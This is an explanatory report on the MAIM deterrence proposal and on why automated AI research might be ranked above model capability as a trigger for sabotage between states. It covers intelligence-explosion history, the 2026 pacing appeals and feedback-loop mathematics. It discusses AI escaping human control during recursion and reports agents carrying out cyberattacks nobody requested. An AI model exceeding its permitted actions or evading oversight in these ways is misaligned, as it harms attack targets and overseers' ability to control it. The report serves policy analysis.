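# Why Automated AI Research Is Ranked Above Model Capability as a Trigger for Deterrence Between States

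## The deterrence proposal and the argument in outline

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed system of deterrence between states, in which any country that tries to dominate the others through artificial intelligence (AI) must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

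A system of deterrence by sabotage has to define what triggers the sabotage. The trigger could be a model that passes some level of ability, for instance in breaking into computer networks, or it could be the use of AI to automate AI research. Some strategists hold that states should deter automated research more firmly than the possession of any particular model. They argue that research done by AI would speed up further research, so a country slightly ahead could be far ahead before its rivals had time to react.

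### AI research and its automation

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them through training, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until it becomes good at predicting text or completing tasks. A full-scale training run can keep tens of thousands of specialised chips busy for months. Before a run, researchers have to think of a better network design, data mix or training method, write the code, test the idea in small, cheap experiments, and judge from the results whether to use it. Most of this work is unglamorous. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, lists adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing model outputs and finding ways to get more performance from the same hardware.

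AI systems now do a growing share of these tasks. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe them as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Full automation is another matter. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, did not expect it in 2026, but thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept below the frontier. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

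The deterrence argument depends on the difference between AI that only assists researchers, as it does today, and AI that does the research on its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for the latter, which they describe as "fully autonomous AI research and development". In a recursion, many AIs together design the next generation of AI, that generation designs the one after it, and no human researcher carries out any necessary step. A company whose engineers let AI write nearly all their code, but still choose the experiments and interpret the results, has only partly automated its research and has not begun a recursion.

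Two related terms are easy to confuse with this one. "Recursive self-improvement" is the older and broader name for AI that builds better AI. An "intelligence explosion" is a possible result of a recursion, in which capability grows very fast and does not soon level off, but a recursion could also start and then stall. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it.

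The definition is clear on paper but probably harder to apply in a laboratory. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball expects automation to arrive without any single recognisable event, and almost entirely out of public view. A group of international scientists faced the same difficulty in 2024 when they proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. If a manager signs off each week on research plans that nobody on the staff can evaluate any longer, the process still formally requires a human, but it is hard to say whether a recursion has begun.

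### How MAIM would work

A state deters a rival from an action by threatening consequences that make the action less attractive. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses Taiwan as an example. The United States wants to prevent a Chinese invasion. Its trigger, or red line, is the start of a large-scale attack, and its threat is possible military intervention together with severe economic damage. A state does not have to announce its trigger if its rivals can infer roughly where it lies. Abecassis sets three tests for a good trigger. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to detect the crossing and communicate the line clearly.

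Under MAD, a state that attacks suffers retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on sabotaging a threatening project before it can deliver anything. A government considering such a project therefore expects to spend the money and get nothing for it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can deter even if the victim would never learn who carried out the sabotage.

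Hendrycks and Khoja also think states have the means. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacentres to hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. A state would climb it in steps so that its rival could see the danger growing and back down. MIRI's essay notes that the threat shifts from wrecking a rival's project, which denies it what it hoped to gain, to attacking its other assets as punishment, which strategists often consider a less stable basis for deterrence.

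To keep deterrence from getting out of hand, the proposal would have states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and accept inspections. AI systems might carry out some of these inspections so that inspectors learn as little as possible about the code. Distance from cities matters because the easiest way to stop a datacentre, Hendrycks has suggested, is to disable the power plant beside it, and this would do much more harm if the plant also supplied a city.

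In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes a description from a recommendation. The description is that some rough form of MAIM is already the default, because large training runs are conspicuous and vulnerable. The recommendation is that states should deliberately build a better form of it. Mowshowitz doubts the description, which holds only if every major power believes that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) is a real prospect, that some rival will escalate to stop it, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. The choice of trigger belongs mainly to the recommendation, since only states that mean to build such a regime have to decide what will trigger a response.

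### The argument in six premises

The case for putting recursion first can be set out as follows.

1. **Automated research feeds on itself.** AI that does research produces better AI, which does the next round of research better or faster. A developer can also run one good AI researcher in many copies at once.
2. **Full automation removes a limit that partial automation keeps.** As long as people have to do or decide some necessary part of the work, everything else eventually waits for them. Without them, the pace depends on the machines.
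3. **A small lead then grows.** The project that starts a recursion first improves at machine speed while its rival still works at human speed, so a head start of a few months comes to represent far more than a few months of ordinary progress.
4. **The lead becomes power over rivals.** A state with vastly better AI scientists and engineers could develop weapons that others cannot match, and might even undermine their nuclear deterrents.
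5. **Capability tests show this too late.** A test measures what a particular model can do. By the time a result is alarming enough to justify action, the process that produced the model may already have produced a better one.
6. **States can still act if they watch the process.** A recursion would last long enough, and leave enough traces, for a rival to notice it and disrupt it.

It follows that states should treat the start of a recursion as their first trigger, ahead of the possession of any particular model.

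Hendrycks and Khoja assert much of this outright. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had objected that a decisive advantage for either the United States or China is doubtful because the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country with recursive development could scale up its research so dramatically that today's narrow gap would be a poor guide to the future one. They also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Such a lead would end in what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a strategic monopoly, in which one state completely dominates all others, including those with nuclear weapons.

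The claims about feedback, full automation, growing leads and military power give states reason to fear a recursion, but on their own they don't justify ranking it above every other trigger. A government could accept all four and still prefer to act on test results, if the tests gave it enough notice. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the claims that tests come too late and that states can still stop a recursion they are monitoring. It also depends on how much of the acceleration requires full automation. If AI that does nine-tenths of the work already delivers most of the acceleration, a state that waits for full automation will act too late to prevent most of the danger.

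The premises are also in tension, because a faster recursion makes it more plausible that a lead of a few months turns into dominance but less plausible that anyone can step in. The argument works only if the recursion is fast enough to outrun a competitor and slow enough for an intelligence service to detect and a government to act on. Hendrycks and Khoja think the likely duration, months to years, falls in that range, though Abecassis considers a much faster recursion possible. States may also struggle to observe each other's progress at any speed, a problem raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

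The proponents' second reason for deterring a recursion is that AIs designing their successors with minimal human oversight might escape everyone's control and endanger even the developer's allies.

### What the proponents have said about ranking triggers

The ranking is partly a reconstruction. Its advocates come close to stating it, but the texts point in more than one direction.

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to endorsing this ranking. They describe recursion as "a specific activity worth deterring" and write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation by themselves. They want states to tie threats of sabotage to especially risky ways of developing AI, so that a determined rival at least has a reason to choose safer ones. Hendrycks had earlier made a similar suggestion in a post on X, quoted by MIRI, that called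 fully automated research by thousands of AIs "an example red line" and the most credible path to superintelligence. Calling it an example leaves room for other red lines, and Abecassis observes that the original paper does not define its red line precisely.

Hendrycks and Khoja also dismiss "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI about as able as a person across most tasks) as a vacuous threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations. They object to the term's vagueness, so their objection does not apply to precise capability thresholds, such as a specified success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks.

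Other passages treat capability itself as what states will fight over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", regardless of how the disadvantage arises. Hendrycks repeated the point in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online forum post presenting the paper, and explained it by the prospect of "superweapons" that could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The paper's appendix also lists fully autonomous AI research alongside highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as "critical capabilities", without ranking them.

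In a podcast for the national security site Lawfare, published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that it is often useful in geopolitics to discuss specific capabilities, and he compared how superpowers would react to several of them. He said expert virology would not necessarily give superpowers a reason to sabotage each other, because the main danger comes from terrorists and both sides would want to keep it out of terrorists' hands. Some cyber capabilities might give them a reason, and AI that let one state find another's nuclear submarines could be even more destabilising. He later described automated research as potentially explosive and predicted that states would try to forestall it.

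The submarine example is awkward for a strict ranking. A submarine tracker involves no recursion, yet it threatens a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, which is the kind of threat to survival that MAIM is supposed to address. The proponents' best reply is probably a point Hendrycks and Khoja make in passing, that the ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else matters more than any specific superweapon. On that view, recursion comes first because it could produce the tracker and many other things, though a state might still have good reason to act against the tracker alone.

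Of the six premises, the claim that tests come too late relies most on this report's reconstruction of the argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a moratorium that would begin once models crossed some hazardous threshold, but chiefly because rival states would have strong incentives to continue and no reliable way to check on each other. That objection is about trust, and it would also apply to a ban on recursion. Their case for acting early rests on the general logic of preemption, under which a state disables a rival's project rather than waiting for the rival to turn a superintelligence into a weapon.

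The idea of attaching a trigger to the research process has spread beyond deterrence. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes a way to do this. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI through the economy. Like the deterrence proposal, the plan gives automated research its own threshold, but it applies to domestic companies and does not involve threats of sabotage.

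The proponents of MAIM want to deter any one state from starting a recursion alone and in a hurry, not to forbid recursion forever. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave room for a slow, supervised recursion, and in the Lawfare interview Hendrycks spoke of a later, more multilateral effort with clear sharing of the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the line at recursion as provisional, since it may prove too close to superintelligence to serve as a workable trigger. If so, they suggest, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins.

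## From intelligence explosion theory to national security strategy

The idea that machines might improve beyond human abilities is almost as old as the electronic computer, but for decades it had little to do with rivalry between states. The computer scientist Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, suggesting that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *Superintelligence Strategy* quotes this line at the start of its discussion of recursion. Turing's reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, not that they would design other machines.

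### Good's inference and its missing premise

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the feedback loop in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it "could design even better machines". Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit that condition, as MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did in 2013 when he ended his quotation of the passage just before it.

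Good's inference proves less than he thought. It gives a reason to expect one improvement, because a machine that beats people at everything should also beat them at designing its successor. But the successor is a better machine, so it may be harder to improve on. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and successive improvements add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time. Each machine is better than the last, but the score never reaches 120. To get an explosion, Good also had to assume that designing machines gets no harder as they improve, or at least that the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty. He gave no argument for this assumption and wrote only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

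Good eventually connected the idea with international rivalry. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction", and thought international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover. Good made this remark in passing and did not build a theory on it.

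### Could one project outrun the world?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts, later collected in a book. Its foreword describes the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". Their disagreement about where this would happen matters more for the history of deterrence. Yudkowsky thought a single project might pull ahead of everyone else on Earth, while Hanson thought any acceleration would be spread across the economy.

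Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI's discoveries about intelligence could change the AI making them, whereas human scientists keep the same brains whatever they discover. He also pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet it enabled people to build cities and go to the moon. This suggested that returns from improving a brain do not diminish steeply just above the chimpanzee's level. He also compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where each splitting atom caused on average 1.0006 further atoms to split. The reaction grew because this number was slightly above one, and it would have died out if the number had been slightly below. Self-improvement might likewise look unimpressive until it passed a critical point.

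Hanson accepted that growth could speed up sharply. Hanson estimated that the human economy took roughly 250,000 years to double when people lived by hunting, about 1,000 years under farming and about 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size could bring an economy that doubles in weeks or months. But no single tribe of farmers or owner of factories had taken over the world during the earlier jumps, because useful innovations spread through leaks, copying and trade. Hanson also doubted that intelligence rests on a few deep insights that one team could find and keep. If a capable mind needs a vast stock of knowledge and many small tools, a project cut off from the rest of the economy would fall behind.

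Neither side persuaded the other, and later developments have supported parts of both positions. Frontier AI came from a few enormous companies that draw on much of humanity's written record and quickly pick up each other's methods, which is closer to what Hanson expected than a small team with a secret design would have been. But those companies now use their best models to build the next ones, often before anybody outside can use them, so it is still unclear whether one company or country could pull ahead. The case for deterring recursion depends on the answer. If the gains leak to everyone within weeks, a recursion in one country would make its rivals stronger too, and they would have much less reason to fear domination, though they might still fear that the AI would escape control.

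Yudkowsky returned to Good's missing premise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 93-page report from 2013. According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement of the report, economists had written several formulas for sharp speedups in growth, but hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's thesis. Yudkowsky proposed that the key quantity was the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. An intelligence explosion would continue if this return were high and die out if it were low.

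The evidence Yudkowsky collected was hard to interpret. The report considers human evolution, the progress of chess programs and Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law could be taken as evidence that improvement continues at a steady rate almost by itself, but chipmakers kept spending more to achieve it, and their engineers' brains got no faster. If the engineers had run on the chips they designed, they might have finished each new generation sooner than the last. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Good had treated the explosion as a deduction, but after this report it was easier to see it as an empirical question on which few measurements existed. The 2008 debate had centered on who would own the machine, which was not the report's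 central question.

### Bostrom and the front-runner

Nick Bostrom brought the two problems together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced them to a wide readership. Bostrom starts by expressing the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as the "optimisation power" that people and machines apply to the task, divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to further improvement. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more of the optimisation power than its human developers do. After that, each improvement increases the optimisation power available for the next, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises to match.

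Good's missing premise reappears here as the question of whether recalcitrance would rise. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay that uses Bostrom's terms, finds the historical record ambiguous. Costs in many industries have fallen exponentially, which suggests low recalcitrance. But in industries that Nagy and colleagues studied in 2013, each halving of cost required more than one doubling of output, so progress that looks automatic can depend on increasing effort. The essay also notes that in many cases returns diminish as people keep optimising the same system.

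More consequentially, Bostrom compared the length of this acceleration, or takeoff, with the gap between competitors. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days; a moderate one, months or years; and a slow one, decades or centuries. Bostrom asked whether the leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the next competitor starts its own. If it lasts decades, competitors have time to copy, spy and recruit. For takeoffs in between, the outcome depends on the usual gap between rivals.

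Bostrom estimated that gap from twentieth-century technology races, in which the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States. A six-month AI takeoff would finish well within a gap as long as that one. The deterrence argument still depends on comparing the length of the takeoff with the length of the gap. Hanson's objection fits this framework because leaked ideas shorten the gap.

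Bostrom's book also made the intelligence explosion a political idea. In Good's paper, the explosion happens to humanity as a whole and is a blessing or a disaster depending on whether the machine is docile. In Bostrom's book, one group gets there first, and everyone else has to live with the result even if the machine obeys its owner perfectly. A government that accepts this reasoning has grounds to care which country leads and by how many months. Bostrom considered the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent and asked why the United States had not used it to establish a single world authority. For AI, Bostrom favoured collaboration, under the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. The book does not describe a system of deterrence by sabotage.

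### How the loop became a matter for governments

The idea reached policy by two routes, only one of which drew on Bostrom's comparison of leads. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement containing the rule against self-improvement without human approval. Signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The rule also covered AI systems creating new ones of equal or greater ability. It was one of five red lines and was not ranked above the other four, which were power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception of the AI's own developers.

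The Beijing statement addressed the risk of losing control of AI, which was the worry in Good's proviso. It left out the race for a decisive advantage, which was probably sensible for a group that needed both Chinese and American signatures. It did not suggest that states should threaten one another. The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. This thinking spread widely, and by 2025, according to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, researchers, governments and the leading companies had all acknowledged risks from autonomous AI research, and many developers had published safety policies that covered it.

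Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the other route three months after the Beijing meeting. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, predicted that companies would soon run millions of automated AI researchers, which could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. Aschenbrenner argued that a country a year or two ahead in superintelligence could have a military advantage as overwhelming as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He therefore urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and predicted a government project to build superintelligence. He also wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage of the intelligence explosion.

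Bostrom discussed the leading project in the abstract, and Aschenbrenner argued that it should be American. He was still concerned for humanity as a whole, but he thought its safety depended on the United States winning. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise but reject his conclusion. They reason that if a lead in automated research could bring lasting dominance, China can see this as well as the United States can and will not wait to be dominated. A giant American facility in the desert would be visible from space and open to attack, and a large fraction of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. If the prospect of dominance is a reason for one state to race, it is an equally good reason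 for its rival to sabotage the race, and MAIM is an attempt to build a strategy on that symmetry.

Their paper also changed the idea of self-improvement. In most earlier accounts, one machine rewrites itself or designs a single successor, whereas in a recursion a whole population of AIs does the work. The paper describes a world-class AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, and supposes that its owner makes 10,000 copies. It does not assume that progress would rise in proportion to this labour, but notes that a tenfold speedup overall would already fit a decade of AI development into a year. A recursion combines the huge numbers of machine minds that Hanson expected with the single leading project that Yudkowsky expected. Hanson had thought the gains would be spread across the economy, and Yudkowsky had thought the project would have a single mind at its centre.

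Replacing a lone program that edits its own code with thousands of AI researchers makes the idea more useful to a strategist. The lone program might need little hardware, and an intelligence service would have little hope of finding it. Ten thousand fast AI researchers and their experiments need datacentres, chips and electricity, all of which a rival can look for and attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that even without explosive improvement, a recursion might let one state outpace its rivals and keep the advantage for years. Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence far behind becomes the extreme case. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it depends more on whether a merely fast recursion would give one state dominance.

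Loss of control is also part of the argument. *Superintelligence Strategy* introduces recursion in its discussion of that danger, and its authors think that a state which started a recursion at full speed with present safeguards would probably lose control of it. They fear that competition would make leaders accept that risk. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In an AI race, the authors warn, officials might accept a risk of more than ten per cent if the alternative was losing to an adversary.

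The authors cite two examples to show that such fears can lead states to consider attacking first. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These examples show only that attacks were considered, since the United States carried out neither and both countries got the bomb.

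The paper adds little on Good's missing premise. Its discussion of recursion cites Turing and Good, reports that the three most-cited AI researchers, Bengio, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, consider an intelligence explosion a credible risk, and offers the tenfold speedup as an illustration. It does not provide the estimate of returns that Yudkowsky asked for in 2013. A state need not be certain about a danger to deter it, but a threat to bomb a datacentre needs better support than most precautions do.

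### The calls for pacing in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many of the people automating AI research were among those most worried about it. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said the company was handing more and more of its development work to AI. It defined recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and said Anthropic had not reached that point. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They expected Anthropic to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

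Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a coordinated pause would be hard to arrange. A company that paused alone would mostly change which company was ahead, so several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The incentive to cheat would be enormous, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a class of missiles and inspected each other's compliance, as proof that states can build such systems. But they add that such arrangements took decades to develop, and that there is not that much time with AI.

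The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. It warns of a real risk that automated research will accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The employees want Washington to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they do not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An early version carried 1,171 names, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. On 4 August the congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement and called for mandatory rules.

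The employees' reasoning about competition resembles that of the deterrence strategists. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own interest both end up worse off. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment likening the moment when AI becomes good enough at creating better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

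Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He was also concerned about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this; and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

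Amodei uses the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Favaro and Clark did three months earlier. They reserved it for full autonomy, which Anthropic had not reached. Amodei writes that it is "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic, but he means partial automation. A foreign government that had made recursive self-improvement its red line could therefore read the September essay as an announcement that American companies had begun to cross it.

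Amodei removed some of the ambiguity in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. As a small first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making sure the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei called that delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Of all these proposals, the 14-day wait acts most directly on the loop, since it lengthens the time between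 finishing one model and using it to build the next. But it is short and voluntary, and the company describes it as experimental.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doesn't trust the industry to set its own pace. Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that preserved the existing order would benefit the leading company. This suspicion would be stronger between countries, because Amodei wants to preserve the American lead. The November essay supports safety talks with China alongside continued export controls, and rejects a halt to AI development partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

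None of these appeals involves one state sabotaging another. Like MAIM's proponents, those making the appeals believe that AI research could accelerate itself beyond human control and that nobody will slow down alone. But the pacing proposals rely on law, inspection and agreement to maintain restraint, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. Amodei hopes to slow AI without giving up America's advantage, but under MAIM, China would act to prevent a large American advantage.

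Both approaches require states to know what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect satellites to find undeclared datacentres easily, while Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos. The two judgements are compatible, because satellite images can show a datacentre but not whether the AI running there is answering customers' questions or designing the next generation of AI.

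## How automated research feeds back into itself

A datacentre that switches from serving customers to designing the next generation of AI can raise its own output without new chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, and that research produces better software. Good assumed in 1965 that this loop would speed up, but it could also hold steady or fade. Economists and mathematicians have since reduced the question of which outcome to expect to a few numbers that are hard to measure.

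### One turn of the loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine how the loop would run on a fixed stock of chips. The loop begins when a developer finishes training an AI that can do every task in software research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the AI can then run many copies. For a frontier model of early 2025, they estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected many millions within a few years. The number grows because, under the usual recipe for sizing models, a developer who uses 100 times as much computing power for training gets a model that needs only about 10 times as much to run. The chips needed for the bigger training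 run can therefore run about 10 times as many copies.

The copies then look for better software, which includes the neural network's design, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding, meaning the programs around a model that let it use tools or divide up a job. One measure of progress is how much less computing power a given result requires. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

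Finally, the developer uses the improved software to run more AI researchers or to train a more capable model. If the software has become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Eth and Davidson measure both kinds of gain in doublings of software, and they count a gain in capability as one doubling if it adds as much to research output as doubling the number of copies would. The next round starts with more AI researchers or more capable ones.

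A recursion could begin without any sudden jump in the pace of progress. An early automated researcher might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect this stage to be short because they estimate that the cost of running a given AI already halves about every six months.

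### What the proponents' numbers imply

*Superintelligence Strategy* supposes that 10,000 fast AI copies, equal to a million human researchers, would speed up progress only tenfold. It does not specify how many people the million would replace. If a leading developer has 1,000 researchers, a figure assumed here for the arithmetic, labour rises a thousandfold while the pace of progress rises tenfold. Ten is the cube root of 1,000, so the pace grows as labour to the power of one third, and doubling it takes eight times the workforce. The exponent would be one half with 10,000 researchers at the start, and one quarter with 100.

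On any of these assumptions, the illustration gives a fairly cautious estimate of what extra labour can do. Caution is reasonable because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, and because the chips available for experiments do not multiply along with the researchers. The first problem may be smaller for AI researchers, because they can share memories and start as exact copies of one another. Part of the million also comes from speed, and making a researcher think 100 times faster does not add more people to coordinate.

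The tenfold figure describes the pace at one moment. To fit a decade of development into a year, as the authors suggest, a project would have to stay ten times as fast for the whole year, even as it used up the easier ideas. It can do this only if each improvement adds enough research effort to offset the greater difficulty of the next.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Eth and Davidson use a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month to show how the feedback loop can slow down or speed up. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first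 three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued there would be infinitely many doublings by the end of the eighth month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the loop speeds up in the second because the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

The standard model expresses this in an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

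dS/dt = k R^λ S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, dS/dt is the rate at which it rises, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and it is about one third in the proponents' illustration. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

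While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Under full automation on fixed chips, R is proportional to S, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Substituting S for R and dividing both sides by S gives a percentage growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each improvement raises the growth rate if r is above 1, leaves it unchanged if r is exactly 1, and lowers it if r is below 1.

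The same equation implies that, if λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months, which is close to Eth and Davidson's estimate of the recent pace. It therefore leaves out any initial jump from automation and shows only the effect of the feedback.

| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
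|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 24 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 59 months |

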